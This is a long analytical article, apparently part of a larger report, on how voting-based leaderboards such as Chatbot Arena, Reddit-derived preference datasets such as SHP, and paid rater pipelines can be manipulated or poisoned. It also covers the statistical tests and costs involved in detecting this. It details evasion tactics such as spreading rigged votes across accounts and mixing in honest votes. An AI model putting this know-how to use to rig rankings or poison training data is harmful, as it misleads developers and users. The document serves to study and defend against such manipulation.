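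An attacker may need far fewer votes than ten percent of a large dataset to change a model's rank. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated attacks on a log of 1.7 million votes. Moving a model in the top five up or down by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127.

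The attacker also had to submit many prompts without voting, because the site chooses which models answer. Those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, or 66 per vote. The simulation assumed that the attacker could recognise the favoured model's answers 95% of the time.

An attacker can also use comparisons in which the favoured model does not appear. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can slightly change the favoured model's rank. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 new votes under ideal conditions for the attacker in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Using only comparisons that included the favoured model raised it by about four places on average, while using every comparison raised it by about ten. Most of the models in this test were small or already fairly old.

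All of these attacks were simulations. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated prompts to the live site, but they voted only for ties to avoid distorting the results. In January 2025, the operators stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. No confirmed rigging campaign seems to have been publicly reported since then, though a careful campaign could escape the tests described below.

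Later criticism has mostly concerned other problems. The Decoder covered a dispute over whether the site favours large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. In a dataset of 55,000, that would be about two votes. The removed votes were presumably chosen for their effect, but a filter that deletes thousands of honest votes could easily change the top model too.

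A reward model is probably harder to distort in this way. The 3,127 votes that moved a model from fifth to first were about 0.2% of the log. A release of 55,000 randomly chosen votes would contain about 100 of them, spread over unrelated prompts. Someone who wanted to influence training might instead choose answers for their content, regardless of which model wrote them. Tests for unusual preferences among models could miss such a voter.

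### A p-value for every vote

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that compares a voter's choices with past votes on the same pairs of models. For each pair, it records a vote for the model listed first as 0 and a vote for the model listed second as 1. It then calculates

p = (1 + past votes at least as high as the new one) / (1 + all past votes)

Suppose a pair of models has 99 past votes, of which 19 went to the second model. A new vote for the second model has p = (1 + 19)/100 = 0.2. A new vote for the first model, which is scored 0, has p = (1 + 99)/100 = 1, because every past vote is at least 0.

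A value of 0.2 is quite ordinary. In a sample of real comparisons, visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time. If Llama were the second model in the pair, a vote for it would have a p-value of about 0.19. The test therefore combines all of a voter's choices into one number:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

The method comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p exceeds a number x only when p is below e^(−x/2), which happens with probability e^(−x/2). This means −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of these values over j independent votes follows a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, so an analyst can look up how large M is likely to become by chance.

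The site would check M at five random points between a voter's first and hundredth votes, so that nobody could plan around the checks. Checking five times gives chance five opportunities to produce a false alarm, so each check uses one fifth of the overall error level. With an overall level of 5%, each has a level of 1%. The thresholds for a voter whose choices all have p = 0.2 are then:

| Votes cast | M | Threshold | Result |
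|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 13.3 | Passes |
| 10 | 32.2 | 37.6 | Passes |
| 20 | 64.4 | 63.7 | Flagged |

The test is very lenient. If 20% of people prefer the second model in each pair, an honest voter would choose it ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts, yet the voter in the table passes after ten votes. Fisher's method assumes p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but these can only be 0.2 or 1. An honest voter's M would therefore grow by about 0.6 per vote on average, instead of the 2 that the method assumes. Counting the unpopular choices would be stricter, since six out of ten would be enough to flag the voter at the same 1% level.

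The formula as printed also works in only one direction. A vote for the first model always has p = 1 and adds nothing to M, however unpopular that model is. Running the test again with the order reversed would fix this, although the thresholds would have to allow for the extra checks.

The test is also weak for new models, which have few past votes. With only four past votes on a pair, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, and with none it is always 1. The site tends to show new models more often to collect votes quickly. In the live test by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, two models released two days later wrote 20% of the answers. The test therefore has the least data when a model is collecting the votes that will set its first rank.

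### How well the test worked

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users they had manually identified as anomalous, for example because they typed "hi" 100 times or entered garbled text. They also tried it on 25 randomly chosen users with at least 50 votes and normal-looking prompts. At an overall significance level of 10%, the test caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

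The paper calls the method effective and gives a true positive rate of 90%. That figure appears to be the precision, since 13 of the 14 flagged users (93%) were anomalous. The method found only 52% of the anomalous users (its recall), and those it missed had behaved normally some of the time.

Half of the people in this test were anomalous. If only 1% of users were, the same detector's precision would be about 12%. One false alarm among 25 people is too little data to estimate the false positive rate well, so the real precision could be much higher or lower. The anomalous users were careless or strange rather than dishonest, and someone trying to promote a model would probably type more sensible prompts.

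### Accounts that cast only a few votes

Suppose an operator spreads the 20 votes from the earlier example over ten accounts. Each account casts two votes, each with p = 0.2, and has an M of 6.4, well below the threshold of 13.3 for two votes. Pooling the accounts gives an M of 64.4, just above the threshold of 63.7 for 20 votes. The votes therefore fail the test only when the accounts are pooled.

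Most accounts have too few votes to judge individually. The public log contains about 1.8 million votes from 492,000 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four each. If an account has only two votes, there is also only about a 10% chance that any of the five random checks will fall on either of them.

An analyst should decide which accounts to pool using something other than how they voted, such as matching times, which Facebook's systems use to detect fake likes. Pooling accounts because of their votes can make honest people look suspicious. On pairs like those in the example, 4% of honest people would choose the less popular model twice in a row. If 10,000 honest people cast two votes each, about 400 would do so, and any ten of those 400 would fail the test if pooled. Testing thousands of clusters also requires a stricter threshold.

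Deciding which votes belong to one person can be difficult. Chiang and colleagues identified voters by their IP addresses, but several people in an office can share an address, and one person can vote from both home and work.

### Comparing a voter with simulated ones

The likelihood test in Huang and colleagues' paper avoids the mismatch between Fisher's thresholds and simple votes. It starts with an estimate of how likely a normal user is to make each choice. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the voter's whole record, and the test statistic is

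T = −2 × ln(likelihood)

The test then simulates many normal voters. It flags the real voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters have a T at least as high as the real voter's.

If the probabilities in the earlier example of ten unpopular choices come from past votes on each pair, T is again 32.2. Simulated voters who choose the less popular model 20% of the time average a T of only about 10, and almost none reach 32.2, so this test would flag a voter whom the Fisher test passes. Its threshold fits the votes better because the simulations reproduce the actual range of possible votes.

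The result depends on knowing how normal users vote. A baseline that combines everyone's votes mostly describes the largest group of users, and 77% of the conversations in Chiang and colleagues' data were in English. If a low-ranked model writes excellent Indonesian, someone who uses the site only in Indonesian would honestly vote for it repeatedly and could be mistaken for someone rigging the vote. Separate baselines for each language would help, but those for less common languages would contain fewer votes.

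Riggers are also harder to detect when they mix normal votes with dishonest ones. Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that a rigger who used the public ranking to appear normal would reproduce its errors. In their experiments, larger alterations made riggers easier to catch but put more models in the wrong place. The proposal also conflicts with LMArena's promise that anyone can audit the ranking with released data, and those data could help a rigger estimate the true scores.

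### Blocking repetition and discarding unlikely votes

Min and colleagues tested defences against their own simulated attacks. Under one defence, the site suspended any user who made the same choice in 100 comparisons in a row and discarded that user's next 200 votes. This removed 80% of the gain from a strategy of abstaining whenever the favoured model did not appear. The site would lose little honest data, because a genuine visitor who reads 100 pairs of answers without voting contributes nothing to the ranking anyway. However, the team notes that attackers can avoid the rule by varying their choices.

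Another defence is to check each vote separately, which helps when an attacker uses many accounts. The site calculates each model's chance of winning from past scores and discards any vote against a model whose chance was above a cut-off, such as 70%.

This strict filter left much of the damage. The two strategies that used every comparison still raised a model from 92nd place, though the filter cut one strategy's gain from about ten places to six and the other's from about nine to seven. Many of the rigged votes were apparently between fairly evenly matched models, where neither result is improbable enough to discard.

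The filter would also delete many honest votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 75 of 100 honest comparisons. All 25 votes for B go against a favourite with a 75% chance of winning, so the filter discards them, leaving 75 wins for A and none for B. The Bradley–Terry score gap that best fits the original votes is ln(75/25), or 1.10. After filtering, a larger gap always fits these votes better, and only the models' results against other opponents can limit it. If A had won 65 of the 100 comparisons, the filter would have kept every vote.

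Filtering votes by average win rates would be especially harmful in training data. When people prefer the weaker model's answer, that answer may be better for the prompt. The filter deletes these votes and teaches the reward model that the stronger model's answer is always better.

Disagreement is common even among careful judges. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to label a sample of comparisons and check the facts in the answers. Two of these experts agreed in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the models compared. Ordinary visitors agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases. Many unusual votes are therefore honest disagreements or mistakes.

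### Two smaller arenas

3D Arena applies the same kind of voting to models that turn a picture into a three-dimensional object. Visitors must log in with an account from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The site uses a binomial test to compare how often a user disagrees with the community's consensus with how often that would happen by chance, and flags users whose p-value is below 0.00001.

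By May 2025, the site had 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, and the test had flagged 31 accounts. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes this as 99.75% user authenticity, but 31 flagged accounts out of 8,096 leaves 99.62%. Neither percentage measures authenticity, because both include every unflagged user, genuine or not.

Many users had not voted often enough for the test to flag them. If honest people disagree with the consensus 30% of the time, someone who disagreed on every vote would need ten votes to get a p-value below 0.00001. The median user cast eight, so at least half of users would pass however they voted.

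With such a strict threshold, chance alone should flag fewer than one of 8,096 honest users. The 31 flagged accounts were therefore probably unusual, but not necessarily fraudulent. Ebert found that most voters favour attractive objects, while professionals also need a clean underlying structure that they can animate and edit. A professional who judged objects by their structure might repeatedly disagree with the majority.

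SciArena, which compares answers to questions about scientific literature, screens public voters with Chatbot Arena's test. Three of its researchers also reviewed 150 public votes by hand (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *SciArena*, 2025). They felt able to judge 133, and considered 98 of those clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

The 9% of votes judged wrong may all have been honest mistakes, and some of the votes judged reasonable could be fake. This kind of review is still useful for training, because a wrong vote is bad training data for a reward model whoever cast it. However, the review is slow and requires people who understand the subject, so a large site could check only a small sample.

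### Whether old votes are a fair baseline

Both statistical tests for Chatbot Arena assume that people still vote as they did in the past. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this assumption in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They tracked the votes on each pair of models whose versions had not changed, using about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

People became steadily harder to satisfy. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% across all these votes. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

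Changes in who voted do not fully explain the trend, because it also appeared among individual voters. Harder prompts do not seem to explain it either, since controlling for language, difficulty and subject reduced it only slightly. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, but the rise was still 1.65 points a month without them, so a few hyperactive accounts, automated or not, were not the cause.

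Choices between the two answers changed much less. Among votes that chose one of the answers, the stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, at one stage by 9.4 percentage points. From December onwards it remained four to six points below its May level, and it showed no trend in 2024. A test that considers only these votes can reasonably use a baseline from 2024, but a May 2023 baseline would be slightly out of date.

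An outdated baseline would be a more serious problem for a test that also counts rejections of both answers. Suppose 15% of voters rejected both answers from a group of pairs in May 2023. By August 2024, rejections for the same pairs had risen by about 18 points on average, which would bring the rate to 33%. A typical honest person who cast 50 votes would then reject both answers about 16 times, compared with the seven or eight expected under the old baseline. The chance of 16 or more rejections under that baseline is about 0.2%, so a test at the 1% level would flag this person.

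Using only recent votes would reduce the problem, but it would also shrink the baseline, so an attack in progress would make up a larger share of it. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for the drift instead. For each model, they measured the monthly change on pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A detector could use the same correction if most votes on the other pairs were honest.

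### What login, CAPTCHAs and rate limits cost an attacker

Since the statistical tests miss a lot, a site can also make fake votes more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of learning to recognise the model

The last item's estimated cost is about $440. Without other defences, one account could do everything and each action would be almost free, so $440 would be nearly the whole cost. Chatbot Arena already had some protection, including bot detection and limits on use.

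Login raises the price of an account, especially if it requires a phone number or an established profile elsewhere. A rate limit raises the number of accounts needed. CAPTCHAs and a ban on repeated prompts raise the price of each action. For the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first in the simulation, the extra costs might look like this:

| Defence | Assumed price | Added cost |
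|---|---|---|
| Login, with a limit of 100 prompts per account | $2 per account (invented) | $4,120 |
| A CAPTCHA for every prompt | $0.002 each (invented) | $412 |
| No repeated prompts | $2.20 per prompt (Huang and colleagues' estimate) | $453,200 |

The ban on repeated prompts looks by far the most effective, but the estimated cost of evading it assumes that an attacker must learn to recognise the model again for every new prompt. Min and colleagues found that a single classifier could identify models from their answers to prompts it had not seen in training. The real cost could therefore be much lower, particularly for a company promoting its own model, whose answers it already knows well.

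The 100 automated tie votes that Zhao, Rush and Goyal submitted to Chatbot Arena in October 2024 got past its CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Their test was too small to show whether the site would have blocked thousands of votes.

These defences also affect honest visitors. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set its rate limit at the median number of queries that genuine users make, but almost half of those users would want to make more. Logging in is no burden for people who already have a suitable account, but some may leave or ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. The votes would then include fewer fakes but represent a narrower range of people and prompts. Limiting each account's share of the training data afterwards would not inconvenience visitors, but it would not protect the live ranking.

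Huang and colleagues accept that no defence will stop an attacker who can pay many people to vote, but such an attacker would still need time. In early August 2024, the site received about 5,800 votes a day, so 3,127 fake votes in one day would have been easy to notice. Spread over three months, they would amount to only 35 a day, or 0.6% of the traffic, but by then newer models might have taken the top places.

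## Upvotes on Reddit

Developers who train on Reddit votes can't compare each voter's choices with other people's, as Chatbot Arena's operators can, because Reddit publishes only the totals. Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, where users post links or questions, comment on them and vote each other's contributions up or down. A post or comment starts with a score of 1, gains a point for each upvote and loses one for each downvote.

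### The threshold for GPT-2's training text

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on millions of web pages. The researchers wanted pages that people had already filtered, but checking them by hand would have cost too much, so they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. They took the score as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", according to a passage quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*.

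Two upvotes were therefore enough to get a page into the collection, and anyone with two spare accounts could have supplied them. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, from a project that rebuilt the dataset, OpenAI also used posts up to December 2017, removed duplicate links and Wikipedia pages, and applied some undisclosed cleaning rules. Because each page counted once, a spammer gained nothing from votes beyond the threshold, but could post the same link repeatedly until one post reached it.

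Like GitHub stars used to select code, these votes only determined which text the model learned from. One planted page among millions would probably have had little effect, except on a subject that few other pages covered.

### Inferring preferences from scores and times

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Stanford intended for training reward models, uses votes more directly. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and a label records which one Reddit users preferred.

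Scores alone are a poor guide to preference because early comments have more time to collect votes. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. The later comment did better despite having less exposure, so the researchers infer that people preferred it. When the earlier comment has the higher score, its lead could come from exposure alone, and they leave the pair out. (One line of the documentation gives the order backwards, but the main explanation and the data fields agree.)

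In an invented example, someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Comment A recommends vinegar, and comment B, posted two hours later, recommends a branded cleaner. The cleaner's manufacturer then uses four accounts, each of which votes B up and A down:

| | Posted | Honest score | Score after the fake votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A (vinegar) | 09:00 | 40 | 36 |
| Comment B (branded cleaner) | 11:00 | 34 | 38 |
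| SHP's label | | None | B preferred |

The four accounts have created a preference for the branded cleaner, but they could also have erased one. If the honest scores had been 34 for A and 40 for B, four accounts voting the other way would have put A ahead, and the pair would have disappeared from the dataset.

The fake votes can't reverse an SHP label, because SHP never records the earlier comment as preferred. They could reverse a label based only on scores. ELI5, an older Reddit dataset, supplies comments and scores without preferences. Someone who ranked its comments by score would label A as preferred without the fake votes in the table, and B with them.

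One boosted comment can affect many labels, because SHP takes up to 50 comments from each post and a late comment pushed to the top could be labeled as preferred to 49 others. Fake votes may also attract real ones. Stanford's documentation cites a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues, which found that a high score makes further upvotes more likely.

Stanford used SHP and another dataset to train two preference models, SteamSHP-XL and SteamSHP-Large. A version of the data adapted by others on Hugging Face converts votes into marks out of 10. The preferred comment gets between 5 and 10, with a 10 for any score above 78. In that version, fake votes can change the strength of a preference as well as create one. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor with more than a million rows, adds data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. According to Stanford, Anthropic has also collected preferences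 from Reddit by a different method, but has not published them.

### What an outsider can see

SHP records each comment's text, score and posting time. For each post, it gives the percentage of votes that were upvotes, but not the score. A dataset builder who also collects the post's score can use the two figures to estimate how many people voted. A post with a score of 81 and 90% upvotes has about 100 votes, since 1 + 90 − 10 = 81. But a high percentage could mean that the post is good or that someone bought upvotes.

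An outsider may be able to look up the age of a commenter's account, but this says nothing about the accounts that voted. The individual votes, their times, the voters' identities and their network addresses are all missing. That rules out most of the methods used on other platforms:

| Method | Data it needs | Can an outsider use it on Reddit votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep search, as in CopyCatch and StarScout | Who voted for what, and when | No |
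| Account clusters, as in SynchroTrap | Each account's votes and their times | No |
| Similarity networks, as on X and TikTok | Each account's actions | No, only on posts and comments |
| Tests of a voter's choices, as on Chatbot Arena | Each voter's record | No |
| Looking for sudden jumps in popularity | Scores collected repeatedly | Only while people are still voting |

An outsider can still look for accounts that post similar comments at similar times. This might expose a group of advertisers but not the votes they bought, because an account can vote without writing anything. Comparing accounts has also become harder. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) notes that Reddit now lets users hide their posting history, and that moderators have seen bot farms use this to avoid detection.

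Collecting scores every few minutes would recover some of the timing of votes. If a comment gained 40 points in ten minutes and then none for a day, a dataset builder might reasonably be suspicious. However, a link from a popular website could cause the same jump, and the method doesn't work on old posts whose voting has finished. Reddit also makes large-scale collection difficult. It restricted automated access in 2024 and has sued Anthropic, Perplexity and several data-collection companies over scraping. IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* reports that Reddit plans to test a version of the site mainly for logged-in users in some countries.

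A reward model can't do much to identify fake preferences either. SteamSHP-XL, the better of Stanford's two models, predicted 72.8% of the labels in its test data correctly. A filter that removed every label the model got wrong would delete more than a quarter of the data, and most of those labels could be honest.

### What Reddit removes

Reddit can see the votes themselves. According to PPC Land, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that the company revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day. Reddit reported in April that it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day.

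In July, Reddit said its systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit credited the rise in detections mainly to better tools rather than more spam. The company checks each account for suspicious signals as soon as it is created, and uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype".

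Reddit also said that users were seeing 20% less spam. The Star reports this as a drop from a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares it with the previous three months. The figure measures the spam users see, not the votes Reddit counts.

Like Facebook's count of removed accounts, Reddit's count of revoked votes doesn't show how many fakes remain. Huffman's figure also doesn't separate votes on posts from votes on comments, so it can't be used to estimate how many SHP labels might be wrong.

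The collection date of the scores also matters. PPC Land describes the revoked votes as removed from the public tally. If so, only datasets collected before the removal would include those fake votes. A builder could collect the scores again after a few months and drop any pair whose order had changed. This would also drop some pairs whose order changed because of genuine late votes, but it would let the builder benefit from Reddit's own detection.

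### Vendors on r/Biohackers

*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a different form of manipulation, alleged by the moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental treatments. In 2026, they said companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were planting material on the subreddit so that AI search tools would repeat it. The moderators have banned new posts about both subjects, though users can still discuss them in weekly threads.

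Jacobs describes the method in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*. A vendor's account asks a broad question that people have strong opinions about, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Once real users join in, other accounts mention the vendor's brand in ways that look natural. Many of these accounts are "warmed up", meaning they already have an ordinary-looking posting history. Some belong to real people whom the vendor pays or rewards in other ways.

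These tactics would defeat several simple checks, because the accounts are not new, they have past activity, and the discussion contains plenty of honest comments. One moderator said that spotting the campaigns had come down to pattern recognition, and worried about punishing innocent people.

Search Engine Journal's *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* describes an industry that sells aged accounts, upvotes and ghostwritten threads. The demand probably comes from Reddit's prominence in AI answers. EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* cites figures from Semrush, a marketing software company, in which Reddit appeared in 11.3% of answers from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google AI Mode, and no other site appeared more often.

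This evidence concerns answers that AI tools draw from live searches, and does not show that planted posts or bought votes have changed a trained model. A search tool reads a thread when someone asks a question, so removing the thread can stop it from influencing later answers, but a model trained on the thread could keep what it had learned after Reddit deleted it. The moderators inferred the companies' aims from what they saw on the subreddit, and neither article measures how often the planted posts changed an answer.

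The r/Biohackers campaign cannot have affected SHP, which contains only posts made before 2023 and does not include that subreddit. But a new dataset built the same way could pick up similar threads. If a vendor bought votes for a comment that mentioned its brand, and those votes raised the comment's score above those of earlier comments, the comment would be labelled as the preferred answer.

### Remedies without voting records

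The easiest precaution is to keep only pairs of comments with a large difference in score. Stanford suggests a minimum ratio between the two scores, for reasons unrelated to fraud. In a test on data from a cooking subreddit, a model trained only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, and on no more than five pairs per post, was more accurate on most of the test data. The limit of five pairs would also reduce the damage from a boosted comment, which could otherwise win 49 pairs.

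In the kettle example, a minimum ratio of 2 would raise the number of accounts the manufacturer needs from four to 16, making the scores 50 and 24. But if the honest scores were 3 and 2, the number would rise only from one to two. The rule also makes labels easier to erase. If a later comment leads by 80 points to 40, a single upvote for the earlier one brings the ratio below 2 and removes the pair. Without the rule, removing the pair would take 20 accounts voting on both comments.

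Requiring a minimum gap in votes would protect low-scoring pairs better, but it would remove far more data. The version of SHP on Hugging Face uses 78 as its upper limit because only about 10% of the data exceeds it. Since every comment in SHP has a score of at least 2, requiring a gap of 77 would leave no more than about 10% of the pairs. Most of those would probably come from busy subreddits, where high scores are more common. Any large margin also removes close decisions, which a reward model needs to tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

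Another option is to exclude subreddits or periods with known manipulation. Dropping r/AskDocs, where people ask medical questions, would remove only 1.9% of SHP's pairs. However, Stanford warns that a model trained on one subject does poorly on unrelated ones, so the reward model could score medical answers less accurately. Vendors also have the most reason to manipulate votes on subjects where people spend money, and users may need good advice most on those subjects.

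Excluding subreddits also depends on someone noticing the problem. r/Biohackers would be an obvious candidate because its moderators spoke publicly, but a subreddit with less attentive moderators might stay in the dataset. A cut-off date has a similar weakness, because there may have been earlier campaigns that nobody reported. Using only posts from before 2023 avoids the campaigns reported in 2026, but it also leaves out everything people have learned since 2023.

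Ideally, Reddit would supply corrected scores. It could do this without identifying voters, for example by giving the number of revoked votes for each comment. A dataset builder could then calculate the labels with and without those votes and see how many labels changed. SHP was built without direct communication with Reddit, so it had no such figures.

A builder who relied on corrected scores would have to trust Reddit's detector without being able to check it. If Reddit wrongly revoked the votes of people who shared an office network, nobody outside the company could tell. The correction would also miss votes from paid voters whose accounts look normal, and it would keep any honest votes that the fake ones had attracted.

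## Paid raters who hand their work to AI

A developer who pays for preference data knows far more about its raters than anyone can learn about Reddit's voters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how applicants for this work first sit a video interview with an AI avatar. Mercor, which supplies raters, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. But verifying a rater's identity does not show who makes the judgements once the work begins.

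A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and click whichever one it rates higher, or leave the whole task to an AI agent. In both cases the label comes from a real, verified person's account.

OpenAI's contractors rate ChatGPT's answers and check them for problems such as excessive sycophancy. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. The article is evidence that this happens, but Cox spoke to too few people to estimate how often.

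Raters who use AI usually just want to finish sooner. Unlike someone rigging a leaderboard for a particular model, they don't care which answer wins. Their labels still do harm because they record the AI's habits as if they were people's preferences.

Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, while a chatbot chooses it only 10% of the time. If raters secretly use the chatbot for 20% of the labels, the shorter answer wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of the comparisons, and the preference for short answers disappears from the data. If that 20% came from random clicking instead, the shorter answer would still win 58%. A chatbot with a consistent opposing bias can therefore cancel or reverse a preference that random clicking would only weaken.

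### The estimates from 2023

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

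Researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that ChatGPT had produced from the same instructions. The classifier labelled 21 of 46 new summaries from paid workers (46%) as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. These two results are the source of the often-quoted range of 33–46%. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly lie between 20% and 61%.

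The team also recorded keystrokes but used them only to check the classifier. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still pass this check about one time in six.

In July 2023 the team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), it estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. It then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing this. Four of the groups show the main results:

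| What workers encountered | AI use estimated by the classifier | AI use workers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| A direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| The request, with the abstract shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| The request, with pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences could be due to chance. But the request alone reduced admissions much more than it reduced estimated use, which suggests that some workers just became less willing to admit using AI. Adding an obstacle cut estimated use by almost half compared with no restriction.

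Prevention also had drawbacks. Among summaries classified as human-written, those written after a direct request not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. Disabling paste also removes one of the clearest signs of AI use, so workers who still use AI are harder to find.

### Newer estimates

These figures are a poor guide to 2026, because both the tools and people's habits have changed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each platform, all with approval rates above 98% for earlier work. Their checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of those accounts may have been working together.

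The choice of platform seems to matter a lot, and a good approval rating offers little protection against raters who hand their work to AI. The Prolific figure is uncertain because it is based on four people out of 50, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers to write text, and 44 said they had seen AI-generated responses. That figure counts only researchers who noticed the problem, and the most common clue was an AI-like writing style, which careful workers can disguise.

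All of these estimates concern people who write text or answer surveys. No comparable figure seems to exist for raters who choose between two answers. These raters have less to gain from AI on each task, because clicking takes less effort than writing a summary, but they are also less likely to leave evidence of using it.

### Time, typing and cursor movements

Completion time is the simplest sign. Reading a short prompt and two 300-word answers takes nearly three minutes at 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses after 20 seconds has probably not read them. According to Cox, reviewers of OpenAI's contractors watch for very fast work.

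A minimum time per task would wrongly flag experts who spot a fatal error in the first line and raters whose employers make them hurry. Bianet spoke to a rater whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she exceeded it. A rater who uses AI can avoid the check by waiting before clicking.

Typing records are useful when the task includes writing. In the first Prolific study, the classifier labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when they had not. But people who write their own summaries also paste text. On Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 31 summaries classed as human at the stricter threshold involved pasting, often because workers had reused phrases from the abstract. A rule against pasting would have flagged all 26, and it would also flag people who draft in a word processor.

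For tasks that don't involve writing, a developer can record cursor movements and clicks. Choudhary and colleagues could recognise browser agents even from mouse measurements that did not depend on the task, because the agents' cursors jumped between positions and their clicks had unusual timing. Honest raters who use a touchscreen, keyboard shortcuts or assistive software might look similar to an agent, since they don't move a mouse in the usual way. Cursor data also can't identify raters who read a chatbot's verdict and click it themselves, because their cursor movements are normal.

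Some employers monitor the rater's whole screen. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, describes a tool that took screenshots at random moments and sometimes revealed a chatbot in another tab. The screenshots could cast suspicion on an honest rater who had used the chatbot for something else, and they would miss a rater who consulted it on a phone.

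### Known answers and repeated comparisons

A developer can mix in comparisons where it already knows the correct choice, such as one between a sound answer and an obviously false one. This works well against raters who don't try. One contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training, and a rater who does either would soon fail such a check.

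Testing raters on questions with known answers is a poor way to catch those who use AI, because a model may pass more reliably than a person. Suppose the developer includes 20 such questions and flags anyone who gets four or more wrong. An honest rater who gets 90% right on average has a 13% chance of being flagged. A rater who copies a model that averages 97% has a chance of about 0.3%. The honest rater is then about 50 times as likely to be flagged as the one using AI. Tired raters would be most at risk, along with anyone who has a good reason to disagree with the developer's answer.

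Another test of effort is to show raters the same comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed. Someone who clicks at random will prefer the same answer both times only about half the time. A model will often repeat its choice, so a rater who copies it may again do better on the test than an honest one. Honest raters fail when they find a comparison close and change their minds. Removing inconsistent raters can change the majority verdict in the remaining data.

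A developer could instead look for raters who are too consistent. That might catch someone using AI, but it might also flag a conscientious rater who follows the written guidelines closely or remembers the first comparison.

### Agreement with a language model

A more direct approach is to have a language model answer the same comparisons and check which raters' choices match the model's. But good raters often match too, because a careful person and a capable model will both choose an answer that is clearly better.

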